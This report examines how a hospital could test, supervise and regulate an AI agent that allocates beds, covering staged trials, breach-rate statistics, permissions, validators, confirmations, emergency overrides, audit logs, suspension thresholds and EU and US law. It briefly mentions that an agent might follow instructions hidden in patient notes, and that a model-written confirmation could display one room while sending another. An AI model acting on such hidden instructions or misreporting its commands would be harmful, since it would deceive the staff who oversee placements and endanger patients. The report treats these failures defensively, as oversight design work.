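A hospital that wants better evidence about its own agent could collect it in stages, starting with tests that cannot affect a patient.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The agent receives old bed requests and suggests placements | Suggestions that break a hard rule |
| Simulated dialogue | Testers play bed managers and make difficult requests | Infeasible requests recognised, possible ones wrongly refused, and ambiguous ones that the agent asks about |
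| Shadow running | The agent works on live data, but staff neither see nor act on its advice | Suggested beds that were really usable at that moment |
| Supervised use | Staff see the suggestions and approve or refuse each one | Wrong suggestions accepted, right ones refused, and the time until the patient is in a suitable bed |
| Continued measurement | The agent is in normal use | The same rates over time and after every change |

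Replaying past admissions to test an agent costs little, but the hospital has to reconstruct what staff knew at the time. If a woman with a cough got a bed at 14:00 and her flu result arrived at 16:00, the replay must show that a swab had gone to the laboratory but leave out the result. Otherwise the test will overstate the agent's ability. The old bed records may also be wrong about which beds were free.

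Comparing an agent's suggestions with the beds that staff chose is not a reliable test, because some of those choices were mistakes and others were exceptions that nobody wrote down. It would be better for two bed managers to judge each suggestion without knowing whether it came from the agent or from a colleague. They should judge whole queues as well as single requests. In the São Lucas trial with fictitious patients, the chatbot suggested bed 103a for Maria da Silva when asked about her alone. When it planned for everyone together, it gave 103a to Marisa da Costa and put Maria in 205a. A test of single requests would not reveal whether giving Maria 103a left Marisa without a suitable bed.

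Simulated dialogue can test how the agent handles conversation, which old records rarely include. Testers could ask for "the bed next to Bruno's" when Bruno has moved twice, withdraw an exception halfway through, or answer "yes" when two questions are open. They should type requests in their own words, unlike in the São Lucas session, where the developers did the typing. They should also repeat each request several times and count how many the agent gets right every time.

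Shadow running tests the agent on the hospital's live data, with all its delays, while staff allocate beds without seeing the agent's suggestions. When the agent suggests room 312, somebody can ring the ward to check whether the room is really empty and clean. If the agent would have put one patient in a different bed at noon, its suggestion for another at one o'clock still starts from the bed that staff chose. Shadow running therefore tests each suggestion separately and doesn't show how a day would go if staff followed all of them. It also can't show whether staff would catch the wrong ones.

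To measure how a bed agent affects patients, a hospital needs to use it under supervision, perhaps on two wards and only during the day at first. It could choose at random which shifts have the agent and compare them with the shifts that don't. Suppose the agent cuts wrong placements from 5% to 2.5%. By the usual formula, the hospital would need about 900 placements with the agent and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because placements on the same shift resemble each other. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4.0% to 3.8%, it would need about 147,000 patients in each group. A single hospital can therefore measure changes in wrong placements and waiting times fairly quickly, but it will rarely be able to show that the agent reduces deaths.

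### Three hundred tests without a breach

Suppose the agent gets through 300 independent test cases without once breaking a hard rule. The hospital might conclude that it never does. But if the true rate of breaches is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

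The true rate of broken hard rules could still be about 1%. At 100 placements a day, that would mean one broken rule a day, such as placing an infectious patient in a shared room. The true rate may well be much lower, but this test can't show whether it is. For larger numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

| Tests without a breach | Highest rate still possible | At 100 placements a day |
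|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nine or ten a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every ten days |
| 110,000 | 0.003% | One a year |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the hospital's real requests. Thirty patients with ten differently worded requests each make 300 tests, but an agent that handles one wording of a case correctly will probably handle the others too. At worst, the 300 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would. The planning benchmark had this problem with infeasible cases, because all the hospital attempts came from two tasks.

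The mix of cases matters just as much. If one request in ten involves isolation, 300 typical requests include about 30 that could break the isolation rule. Even if the agent breaks the rule in none of those 30, it might still get the rule wrong for 9.5% of the patients who need isolation. A hospital that cares most about that rule should collect 300 isolation cases and report them separately.

The last row of the table would take three years of shadow running at 100 placements a day, and the agent would have changed several times by then. Testing alone therefore can't show that breaches are as rare as a hospital would want. This is a strong reason to add a validator and aim the tests at what it can't catch, mainly missing rules and wrong facts. The answer key for these tests needs to be separate from the validator's own rule file, or a missing rule will never show up as an error.

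### After the agent goes live

Staff often use a slightly different version of the software from the one that was tested. The Porto Alegre group rebuilt its prototype after the 2021 interviews, and Enda and colleagues have continued to update LLENS since it moved to the hospital network. A new language model, an edited rule or a ward that changes speciality can each invalidate an earlier test result. The replayed cases and simulated dialogues are therefore worth keeping, so that the hospital can rerun them overnight before each change takes effect. The hospital should also add new cases from time to time, since developers who repeatedly see the same failures will end up fitting the agent to the test.

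Bed managers may also become less vigilant, so the hospital needs to keep measuring how many wrong suggestions they accept. Someone who did not make the placements could review a random sample of them each month. If 1% of placements break a hard rule, the chance that a sample contains none of them is 37% for 100 placements and 5% for 300.

Reviewers who rely on the bed request will miss the same facts the agent missed. Laboratory results are a better source for checking isolation decisions. Each week, the infection-control team could use them to list the patients who turned out to need isolation and check which rooms they had been in. This would reveal cases where the emergency nurse left the swab out of the request, the agent suggested a shared room, the validator passed it and the bed manager agreed.

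## What controls do staff and administrators need?

A bed request that leaves out a flu swab misleads both the validator and the bed manager, so hospitals need several controls that don't all fail for the same reason. Most available controls come from design proposals or reasoning about known failures, and nobody appears to have tested a full set of them on bed allocation.

Suppose a bed manager asks an agent at 14:00 for an isolation bed for Ana Lima, a 71-year-old in the emergency department with suspected influenza.

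### Permission to read, propose and write

To answer, the agent has to read the bed record and a few facts about Ana. Connections to a health record typically give software access to far more than that, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design proposal. It recommends a gate that limits an agent to the data its task justifies, so that an agent summarising one patient's heart history can't open other patients' records. A bed agent needs a different limit because it has to know a little about many patients. To place Ana, it may need the sex, age group and isolation status of everyone on a ward, but it doesn't need anyone's psychiatric notes. The hospital could therefore restrict the agent to certain fields instead of certain patients.

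A hospital can let the agent propose placements to the bed manager without letting it change the bed record. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes clinical agents that draft orders or referrals and then wait for a clinician to sign them off. A hospital that wants this arrangement should enforce it in the bed system, because a language model may overlook an instruction such as "never book a bed without approval" or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a patient's notes. If the agent's account has no permission to change bed records, the system will reject any attempt to do so.

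The bed system should also check the permissions of the person typing, such as a porter who asks the agent to move Ana. Otherwise, everyone who can open the chat has the agent's permissions.

### A fresh check, then the validator

Suppose the agent proposes a free isolation room, 312, and the bed manager approves it at 14:10. Even if the system checks the room again before booking it, a colleague could take it between the check and the booking. Databases can prevent a double booking with a version number that goes up whenever an entry changes. If the agent read version 41 of the entry for 312, its command amounts to "book 312 if the entry is still at version 41". If a colleague has booked the room since, the entry is at version 42 and the command fails.

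In a hospital like the one in Botucatu, where staff enter some patient moves only after they have happened, a fresh check of the record may show a bed as free when it already has a patient in it. Calling the ward nurse is slower but more reliable, and is probably worth the time for isolation rooms, which are scarce.

The system also needs a record of where the agent got each fact. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which sets out controls for agents in general, requires an agent to note the source of every value before it writes anything. If a field belongs to a record, the agent must read it from that record rather than rely on the user's word, and it must never carry a value from one record into another. This would stop an agent from assigning Ana the isolation status of the patient it looked up before her.

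Hospitals would have to adapt some of these rules. A nurse who has just seen a patient may know something that isn't in the record yet. If she reports an infection and the record shows none, the agent should assume that the patient needs isolation until somebody resolves the difference. *PolicyGuide* also tells agents to find every record that matches a description and act on them all, rather than ask the user for a missing identifier. That may be efficient for cancelling a customer's orders, but if the bed manager asks for a bed for Maria da Silva and the hospital has two patients of that name, the agent should ask which one.

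The validator then checks the placement against the hospital's rules. It has to sit directly in front of the bed record so that every command to the record passes through it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) puts its safeguards at the same point. It compares three set-ups for agents that write to radiology systems: permissions alone, permissions with 11 fixed rules, and permissions and rules with a language model that reviews the actions the rules allow. The rules require, for example, that any document an agent cites belongs to the right patient and examination. When a rule rejects an action, the agent receives a short code for the reason and may correct the action at most twice.

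The validator should block any placement that breaks a hard rule. If a placement breaks only soft rules, the validator should hold it until an authorised person makes an exception. It would also help to limit how many times the agent can revise a rejected placement, since it might otherwise try one forbidden room after another. After the second rejection, the request should go to the bed manager with a list of every rule the proposed placements broke.

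### What the confirmation should contain

Once Room 312 passes the checks, the system asks the bed manager to confirm. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for general-purpose personal agents, pauses the agent before it uses a tool and shows the user which tool it would use, what values it would send and why. It handles requests for permission separately from questions about missing information. This distinction is useful for bed allocation because a "yes" to "Is Ana still in the emergency department?" shouldn't count as approval to book a room.

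Other parts of the design would need to change. A bed manager shouldn't have to decode the name of a software tool, and the reasons come from the same model that may have made the mistake. *SemaClaw* also keeps a request open for as long as the approval takes, but a request for a bed should expire within minutes. A better confirmation for Ana might contain the following:

| Item | What the bed manager sees |
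|---|---|
| Patient | Ana Lima, 71, patient number 20417, emergency department, bay 6 |
| Bed | 312, single isolation room, medical ward, third floor |
| Rules checked | Isolation, sex, age group, speciality and level of care, all met |
| Not checked | Whether the ward has enough nurses this afternoon |
| Time of data | Bed status at 14:09, clinical request at 13:42, flu result pending |
| Expires | 14:19 |

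The patient number and the bay help the manager notice if the agent has picked the wrong Ana. The manager can see from the times that the clinical facts are older than the bed status, and might call the emergency nurse. The button should read "Book 312 for Ana Lima" instead of "Yes", so that the manager can't approve one placement while thinking of another.

The system should use a fixed template to fill in these details from the command it is about to carry out. If the language model writes the confirmation itself, it could display room 312 but send a command for room 321, and the system would then assign a room the manager had not approved.

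The command can also fail after approval. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* reports that in tests on health records, many agents' actions fail because the commands are invalid. The agent should therefore report the booking as done only when the record shows Ana in 312.

### Refusing and undoing

Refusing a placement should take one click, like approving it, and staff should be able to refuse without giving a reason or facing a penalty. Ward nurses should be able to refuse placements as well as bed managers, because a nurse may know, for example, that a room's door is broken. After a refusal, the agent shouldn't suggest the same room for that patient again unless something has changed. Otherwise staff may eventually accept it just to stop the suggestions.

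Until Ana leaves the emergency department, undoing the placement means cancelling it. The system has to release the room, call off the porter, notify both nurses, and put Ana back in the queue with her original waiting time. If it enters her as a new request, she loses her place because of somebody else's mistake.

Staff cannot undo a patient's move just by reversing the entry. In the simulated hospital used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, reversing a mistaken transfer takes three actions: cleaning the old bed, moving the patient back and cleaning the bed the patient has just left. The simulation has no action for bringing back a discharged patient. Confirmation should therefore be stricter for actions that are harder to undo, and a discharge should always need a doctor's decision.

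Correcting the record doesn't reverse an exposure to infection, so the undo function should automatically ask the infection-control team to follow up any room-mates.

### Recording an exception

Suppose that 312 is unusable and the only other free isolation room is 415, on a surgical ward. Placing Ana there breaks the soft rule that separates clinical from surgical patients. The nurse in charge of beds agrees to it, and the system records the exception:

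| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed by | Carla Reis, nurse in charge of beds |
| Rule relaxed | Clinical patients go to clinical wards |
| Patient and bed | Ana Lima, 20417, in room 415 |
| Reason | No usable isolation room on a medical ward |
| Valid | From 14:20 today until 08:00 tomorrow |

With these fields, the validator can apply an exact test. If $B$ is the set of rules that a placement breaks, the placement may go ahead only if

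$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ in } B:\quad r \text{ is soft and a current exception covers } r \text{ for this patient and this bed}$$

This test would have limited the nurse's exception in the São Lucas trial, which named no rule, to insurance coverage.

The end time should trigger a review, not a move. At 08:00 the system should prompt the bed manager to review whether Ana can now go to a medical ward. It shouldn't mark her as wrongly placed or start looking for a porter.

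A general spoken permission contains almost none of this information. Late on a crowded night, Carla might say, "Just put them wherever there's a bed." Her colleagues would understand that she is relaxing the speciality rule and that isolation still applies. An agent that takes her literally could relax every rule for every patient, with no end time, and this could affect 30 placements before morning. The agent might also have misheard her or picked up a remark she made to somebody else, and a voice is weak proof of who is speaking.

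The agent could still use what Carla said to draft an exception for each patient, with the rule and the bed filled in, and ask her to sign it on screen. If there are too many to sign one at a time, the hospital could allow a group exception that relaxes one soft rule on named wards until 08:00. This is riskier because she wouldn't consider each patient separately, so somebody should check the list of patients the next morning. If staff need the same exception to a rule 40 times a month, the rule probably needs to change, unless the hospital is short of beds.

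### What the controls cost

These controls take time. If a hospital makes 100 placements a day and staff take 20 seconds to read each confirmation, they spend about 33 minutes a day on them. Waiting for approval may add a longer delay. If each request waits an average of six minutes for the bed manager, patients wait a total of 10 extra hours a day. A second approval by the ward would add to both figures.

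Frequent warnings also lose their effect, as with the nurse who dismissed sepsis alerts by reflex. If the validator interrupts staff 40 times a day and they are right to dismiss 38 of the warnings, they will probably start to dismiss them all, including the two that matter. The hospital could show breaches of minor soft rules as a line in the confirmation and interrupt staff only for those that affect patient safety. It should also count how often staff dismiss each warning, and could consider removing any that they almost always dismiss without harm to patients.

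Hard blocks can do the most damage in an emergency. Suppose Bruno, who may have tuberculosis, collapses on a ward and needs intensive care within minutes. The only free intensive care bed is in an open bay, and the validator enforces the isolation rule as a hard block. His doctors may reasonably decide to treat him there with whatever protection they can set up while staff clear a side room. Blocking the placement could kill him. A block can also be mistaken, for example when the record still lists a bed as dirty after the cleaners have finished.

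An emergency placement that breaks a hard rule needs an override, because no exception can relax a hard rule. A senior clinician on duty names the patient and the bed, sees which rules the placement breaks, and briefly describes the emergency. The system then allows the placement immediately and alerts the infection-control team and the receiving ward. The override covers one patient in one bed for a few hours, and somebody who wasn't involved reviews it the next day. The agent must not be able to use or suggest the override. The override should leave some checks on, such as the one that prevents two patients from being assigned to the same bed, because that is impossible even in an emergency.

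The review comes too late for anyone Bruno has already exposed, so the override depends on good judgement at the time. The clinician authorised to use it could be in the operating theatre, which would tempt staff to share a password. Reviewers who know how the case ended may also be unfair to a colleague who had two minutes to decide. If they are too harsh, clinicians may hesitate in the next emergency.

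Perhaps the biggest danger is that overrides become routine. When a hospital is full every night, staff can describe almost any placement as an emergency. If overrides rise from 2 a month to 40, the isolation rule is no longer a hard rule in practice, and administrators need to find more isolation rooms or admit fewer patients.

### Who is responsible for what

The bed manager approves or refuses placements and makes exceptions to soft rules. Ward clinicians state what their patients need, correct factual errors and refuse unusable beds. Administrators decide which rules are hard, who may make exceptions and when to suspend the agent. They also have to provide enough staff for the checks. The technical team maintains the permissions, the validator and the logs, but doesn't set the rules.

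The hospital should keep these powers separate because each group has its own pressures. A programmer might make the isolation rule a soft one to get rid of an error message, and an administrator with a waiting-time target might be tempted to approve placements personally. In a small hospital at night, one person may have to fill two of these roles. The log should record this so that a colleague can check the decisions later.

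| Failure | Control | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read notes it doesn't need | Access to certain fields only | Technical team |
| Somebody has taken the bed since the agent looked | Fresh check as part of the booking | Technical team |
| The free room has a broken door | Refusal by the ward | Ward clinician |
| The agent has confused two patients | Confirmation with patient number and location | Bed manager |
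| An exception spreads to other patients | One rule, patient, bed and end time | Bed manager |
| The isolation rule is missing from the validator | Clinical approval of the rule list | Administrator |
| Emergency overrides become routine | Review of each one and a monthly count | Administrator |
| A new model makes more mistakes | Tests before release and a return to the old version | Technical team |
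| The system is down | Paper bed list and telephone | Bed manager |

### Changes, logs and incidents

A named clinician or administrator should request each rule change, and the last step should be a test on stored cases. The technical team also has to find every place where the rule exists, which could be three places in the Porto Alegre system. Confirmations that are open when the new rule takes effect should expire, because the validator checked them against the old rule.

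A hospital has less control over changes to the language model if an outside company runs it, because the company may update the model without notice. The contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. The team should also keep the previous version ready so that it can switch back within minutes.

To investigate a wrong placement, the hospital needs a log of the original request, the facts the agent read and when it read them, the versions of the model and the rules, the validator's verdict, the person who approved, and the reply from the bed record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends a tamper-evident log, meaning one in which later edits are detectable. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry's text and the code before it:

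$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If somebody changes an entry in the log, the code calculated from it no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. That person could recalculate all of those codes, so the hospital should regularly store a copy of the latest code somewhere they can't reach. This method detects changes to the log, but not entries that were wrong when they were made. The hospital should also limit access to the log because it contains a lot of information about patients.

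An incident review explains little if it concludes only that the bed manager approved the allocation. If the request left out Ana's swab, every later check may have worked as designed. Adding a compulsory question about pending infection tests to the request form would probably help more than retraining the manager. Near misses deserve review too, because they reveal the same weaknesses before anyone is harmed.

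### When to suspend the agent

Administrators should set the thresholds for suspending the agent before it goes live, because busy staff who have come to depend on it will find reasons to keep it running. If the agent writes even one placement that breaks a hard rule, the hospital should withdraw its permission to write while the team investigates.

More ordinary mistakes should be counted over longer than a day, because daily counts are too noisy. Suppose the agent makes 100 suggestions a day, 2% of them are normally wrong, and reviewers can identify all the wrong ones. An alarm set at 7 wrong suggestions a day would go off falsely about once every 220 days, but if the error rate doubled to 4%, it would go off on only about 11% of days. An alarm set at 24 a week would go off falsely about once every two years and would detect the same doubling in about 80% of weeks. These figures assume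 that mistakes occur independently. The hospital could use both a weekly limit and a high daily limit, with the daily one for sudden failures.

The hospital can suspend some of the agent's functions and leave others running. It can withdraw the agent's permission to write and keep it as an adviser, or stop its suggestions and let it only report free beds. Any bed manager should be able to suspend the agent immediately, but restarting it should require both an administrator and the technical team.

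When the agent is unavailable, staff have to allocate beds by hand, as they also do when the network fails. They need a recent, time-stamped copy of the bed list that is available offline, a one-page summary of the rules, ward telephone numbers and paper forms for placements. One person should hold the master list so that two people don't assign the same bed. When the system returns, staff should enter every move from the paper forms and check the record with each ward before the agent gives any advice. An occasional shift without the agent would let staff practise these skills and show whether the forms work.

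A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one because it can go unnoticed. If the connection to the laboratory stops, the bed record still looks normal, but no new infections appear in it. A validator that treats missing facts as false would then treat patients who need isolation as if they did not. The validator should not certify that the isolation rule is met whenever the laboratory data is older than a set limit, and it should show the bed manager the reason.

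### Two proposals from one company

Three executives of Instil-IT, a Hyderabad company, have published two designs that include many of these controls. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, June 2026) proposes a shared platform for all of a hospital's agents. A policy engine checks the user's role, purpose and jurisdiction before any agent gets data, and a permanent log records each action. The platform starts in a read-only mode that can't affect patients, then moves to one area of work, and reaches bed management only in the third stage. Clinicians can override it, the technical team can restore an earlier model, and a named executive is responsible for each type of risk.

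The June paper by Dhar and colleagues does not make clear what they tested. Its abstract describes simulated time savings, and its methods section describes 5,000 synthetic patients. The results section then reports 18 months in "three live hospital setups", but describes only one hospital, of about 450 beds. The time to coordinate a bed assignment there supposedly fell from 48 minutes to 21. The same passage says the time for imaging orders fell by 7%, from 32 minutes to 19, but that is a fall of 41%. The closest the paper comes to testing a control is its report that a second agent, which checked discharge summaries, cut serious errors by 42%, and the same doubts apply to that result. A hospital should ask for the underlying measurements before relying on any of these figures.

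*From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) adds four levels of risk: low, medium, high and safety-critical. Human review is compulsory only for the top two. Assigning a bed on an ordinary ward counts as medium risk, or high if the task overruns its time limit. In the emergency department or intensive care, it counts as high risk, or safety-critical if the task overruns.

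These risk levels depend on the department and the delay but not on the patient or the rule involved. For example, if an agent promptly moved a patient with tuberculosis from one ward into a shared room on another, the move would be rated medium risk and wouldn't require human review. The scheme also appears to give high-risk bed assignments only the standard policies intended for low and medium risks, because it reserves its strictest policies for agents that support clinical decisions and classifies bed assignment as workflow.

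The July tests used 98,952 synthetic workflow records and 12,369 synthetic triage records. They measured how well a model predicted which synthetic patients were at high risk, how quickly the system replied and how much time it saved. The saving for bed assignment was about 11 minutes per task. But the workflow data already contained a duration with AI and a duration without it for every task, so the saving probably reflects what Dhar and colleagues assumed when they generated the data. They also mention a pilot but describe no comparison group. Neither paper reports how many wrong placements its controls stopped. Both are useful as checklists, but they don't demonstrate any benefit to patients.

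### A framework from intensive care

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three tiers according to how much harm a model's error could do, whether the decision is reversible and how much clinical judgement it needs. Six clinicians and informatics specialists based in Australia reviewed publications from January 2020 to January 2025 and agreed on the tiers.

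Tier 1 covers work such as drafting discharge summaries, where a clinician can easily spot and correct errors. Tier 2 covers output that informs clinical thinking, such as guideline summaries. Somebody must check this output against the patient's record or another authoritative source, and a senior clinician must review it if it will inform the patient's management. Tier 3 includes drug doses, ventilator settings and triage, for which Devanand and colleagues would allow language models only in supervised research or formal pilots.

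They tested none of this on patients or staff, and describe the framework as a starting point for research, not a guideline ready for use. The framework doesn't mention bed allocation, but its criteria suit it better than a scheme based on departments and delays. Listing the free beds in intensive care would probably belong in Tier 1. Checking a placement for Bruno would be at least Tier 2, because it informs his care. Choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed is a form of triage, so it belongs in Tier 3. Applied strictly, the framework would require a senior clinician to review many routine suggestions, which would slow the queue.

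Devanand and colleagues also warn of "tier creep", in which a user starts with a low-risk task and drifts into a high-risk one without noticing. A bed manager could do this in three questions: "Which intensive care beds are free?", "Who might be well enough to leave?" and "Who should get the bed?" The framework relies on clinicians to stop occasionally and reassess the task, which is a lot to expect during a night shift. A hospital could instead have the agent answer the first question, answer the second with recorded facts only, and refer the third to the doctor in charge of the unit.

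## What do law and safety standards require?

Regulators mostly classify software by what its maker intends it to do. A bed agent could count as administrative software, as clinical decision support (software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care), as a medical device or, if it ranks emergency patients, as a triage system. Its legal category may change when a bed manager goes from asking which intensive care beds are free to asking who should get one.

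The table compares three versions of an agent: one that lists free beds, one that ranks patients by clinical urgency, and one that updates the bed record after somebody has chosen a patient's bed. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on such an agent, so most entries are inferences from general rules.

| | Lists free beds | Ranks patients by urgency | Moves a patient in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
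| European Union | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk if it ranks emergency department patients, and possibly a medical device | Probably not high-risk, unless it is part of a system that also ranks emergency patients |
| United States | Probably administrative software | Unclear, possibly a medical device | Probably administrative software |
| England | Clinical risk standards apply | Clinical risk standards apply, and medical-device law may too | Clinical risk standards apply |
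| Brazil (medical council's rules) | Probably low risk | Medium or high risk | Medium risk if a person approves each move, otherwise probably high |

### Is a queue for beds a form of triage?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to software that infers its outputs from data or encoded knowledge, but not to programs that only execute rules written by people. It would probably cover MAIDS, which was trained on examples to recognise requests and reasons from an ontology. It probably doesn't cover a simple filter that shows free beds on a screen. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems.

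A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is on the closed list in Annex III. Bed allocation is not on that list. The nearest entry, point 5(d), covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency healthcare patients.

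The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, which is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment. In another example, a system that estimates healing times for "room- and bed-management" falls outside point 5(d). The second example supports the view that ordinary bed management is not triage, but it only covers forecasting when a bed will become free. It leaves open how to classify software that compares two patients who want the same bed.

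A developer would be wise to treat an agent as high-risk if it ranks emergency department patients waiting for ward beds. The draft example covers prioritising patients in an emergency department without specifying what they are waiting for. The entry is meant to protect people whose lives may depend on the order of a queue, which also applies to a critically ill patient waiting for intensive care. A developer could argue that ranking patients for beds isn't triage, because a nurse has already triaged them and a doctor has decided to admit them. The argument for leaving the agent out is stronger if it only ranks ward patients who want to move to a quieter room.

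Adding a confirmation button wouldn't change the classification, because under the draft, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and high-risk systems are required to have human oversight anyway. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment. One of the Commission's examples is a display that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures without evaluating the casualties. By the same reasoning, a screen that shows each emergency patient's recorded urgency and waiting time might qualify, but one that ranks the patients by priority probably wouldn't. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that carry out profiling, which in EU law includes the automated evaluation of a person's health.

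Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. The Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. In a multi-agent system like MAIDS, one agent that ranks emergency patients could therefore make the whole system high-risk, including the agent that writes to the bed record. A separable part that doesn't feed into the ranking could stay outside the high-risk category.

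Another entry, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Choosing a room for a patient whom a doctor has already admitted isn't a decision about eligibility. But in one of the European Commission's examples, a preliminary assessment that helps determine access to healthcare is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. An agent that screened requests for intensive care at a public hospital and forwarded only some of them would closely resemble that example.

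Unlike the AI Act, the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are not legally binding. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. The final version should appear by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but national authorities will probably follow the Commission's reading.

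### When medical-device law applies

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Matching a patient's sex to a room is not a medical purpose, but using blood pressure and oxygen levels to predict which patient is most likely to deteriorate probably is, even if the hospital uses the result only to rank patients waiting for beds.

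Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment, and that requirement would also make an AI system high-risk under the AI Act. If an emergency triage system is not a medical device, the Commission would classify it as high-risk under point 5(d). A developer therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that an agent that ranks emergency patients isn't a device, though the argument could change which procedure and deadline apply.

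The July 2026 amendments in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience, provided that its failure would not endanger health and safety. Describing a bed agent in a regulated patient-monitoring product as an efficiency feature might therefore not be enough to exclude it if a fault could put a patient with tuberculosis in a shared room. The definition matters much less for a bed agent in ordinary hospital software, which is usually not a regulated product.

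These rules may change again. In December 2025 the Commission issued a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that would simplify medical-device law and revise the AI Act's list of product laws. Under the July amendments, which are separate from this proposal, the Act's high-risk requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

### What a European hospital would have to do

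The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The earlier date would apply to a stand-alone agent that ranks emergency patients, but the later date should apply if the agent is high-risk because it is a medical device.

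The amendments did not change Article 14, on human oversight, or Article 26, on the duties of deployers. Deployers are organisations, such as hospitals, that use an AI system in their work. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the experiments with clinical staff suggest is difficult.

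Under Article 26, the hospital has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to health or safety;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
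- tell patients when a system on the Annex III list helps to make decisions about them.

A public hospital that uses a system from that list must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The amendments let the hospital refer to its data-protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including an agent that only lists beds, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amended text doesn't require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a hospital could comply and still have a bed manager who trusts the agent too much.

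Another amendment, Article 4a, lets deployers such as hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for harmful bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A hospital could start with invented patients like Elisa and Davi and use real records only if tests with them were inadequate. It would then have to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

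Hospitals can also become providers. If a hospital buys a chatbot that lists beds and sets it up to rank emergency patients, it takes on the provider's duties for the new use. The original developer must then supply documentation and information about known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the chatbot to a high-risk use. Many developers will presumably do so in their contracts. A hospital that builds its own ranking agent on a general-purpose language model would be the provider from the start.

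### Two exclusions in American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software if it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative support for a health care facility, and the statute's examples include appointment schedules, admissions and inventory management. Listing free beds fits this exclusion well. Recording a move that a nurse has chosen probably does too, although an error in the record can still harm a patient.

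The other relevant exclusion covers clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. First, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the software must not be intended to process medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that records them. An agent that ranked patients by analysing the heart trace from a bedside monitor would fail this condition. Second, the software must work with medical information. Third, it must make its recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. Fourth, that professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

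These conditions are hard to apply to a bed queue. Ranking Elisa ahead of Davi is not obviously a recommendation about treatment, and the bed manager may be an administrator rather than a health professional, as one of the participants at São Lucas was. If the agent only names Davi, nobody can review the basis for its choice. The case for exclusion would be stronger if the agent showed both patients' urgency, their waiting times and the weight given to each factor. A developer could also argue that software for ordering a bed queue does not meet the basic definition of a device and so needs no exclusion. That argument is weaker if the agent calculates clinical urgency itself.

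The FDA's latest guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many of the earlier policies.

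The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has removed this wording. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules (known as "enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This would be little help to an agent that names Davi when Elisa is an equally reasonable choice.

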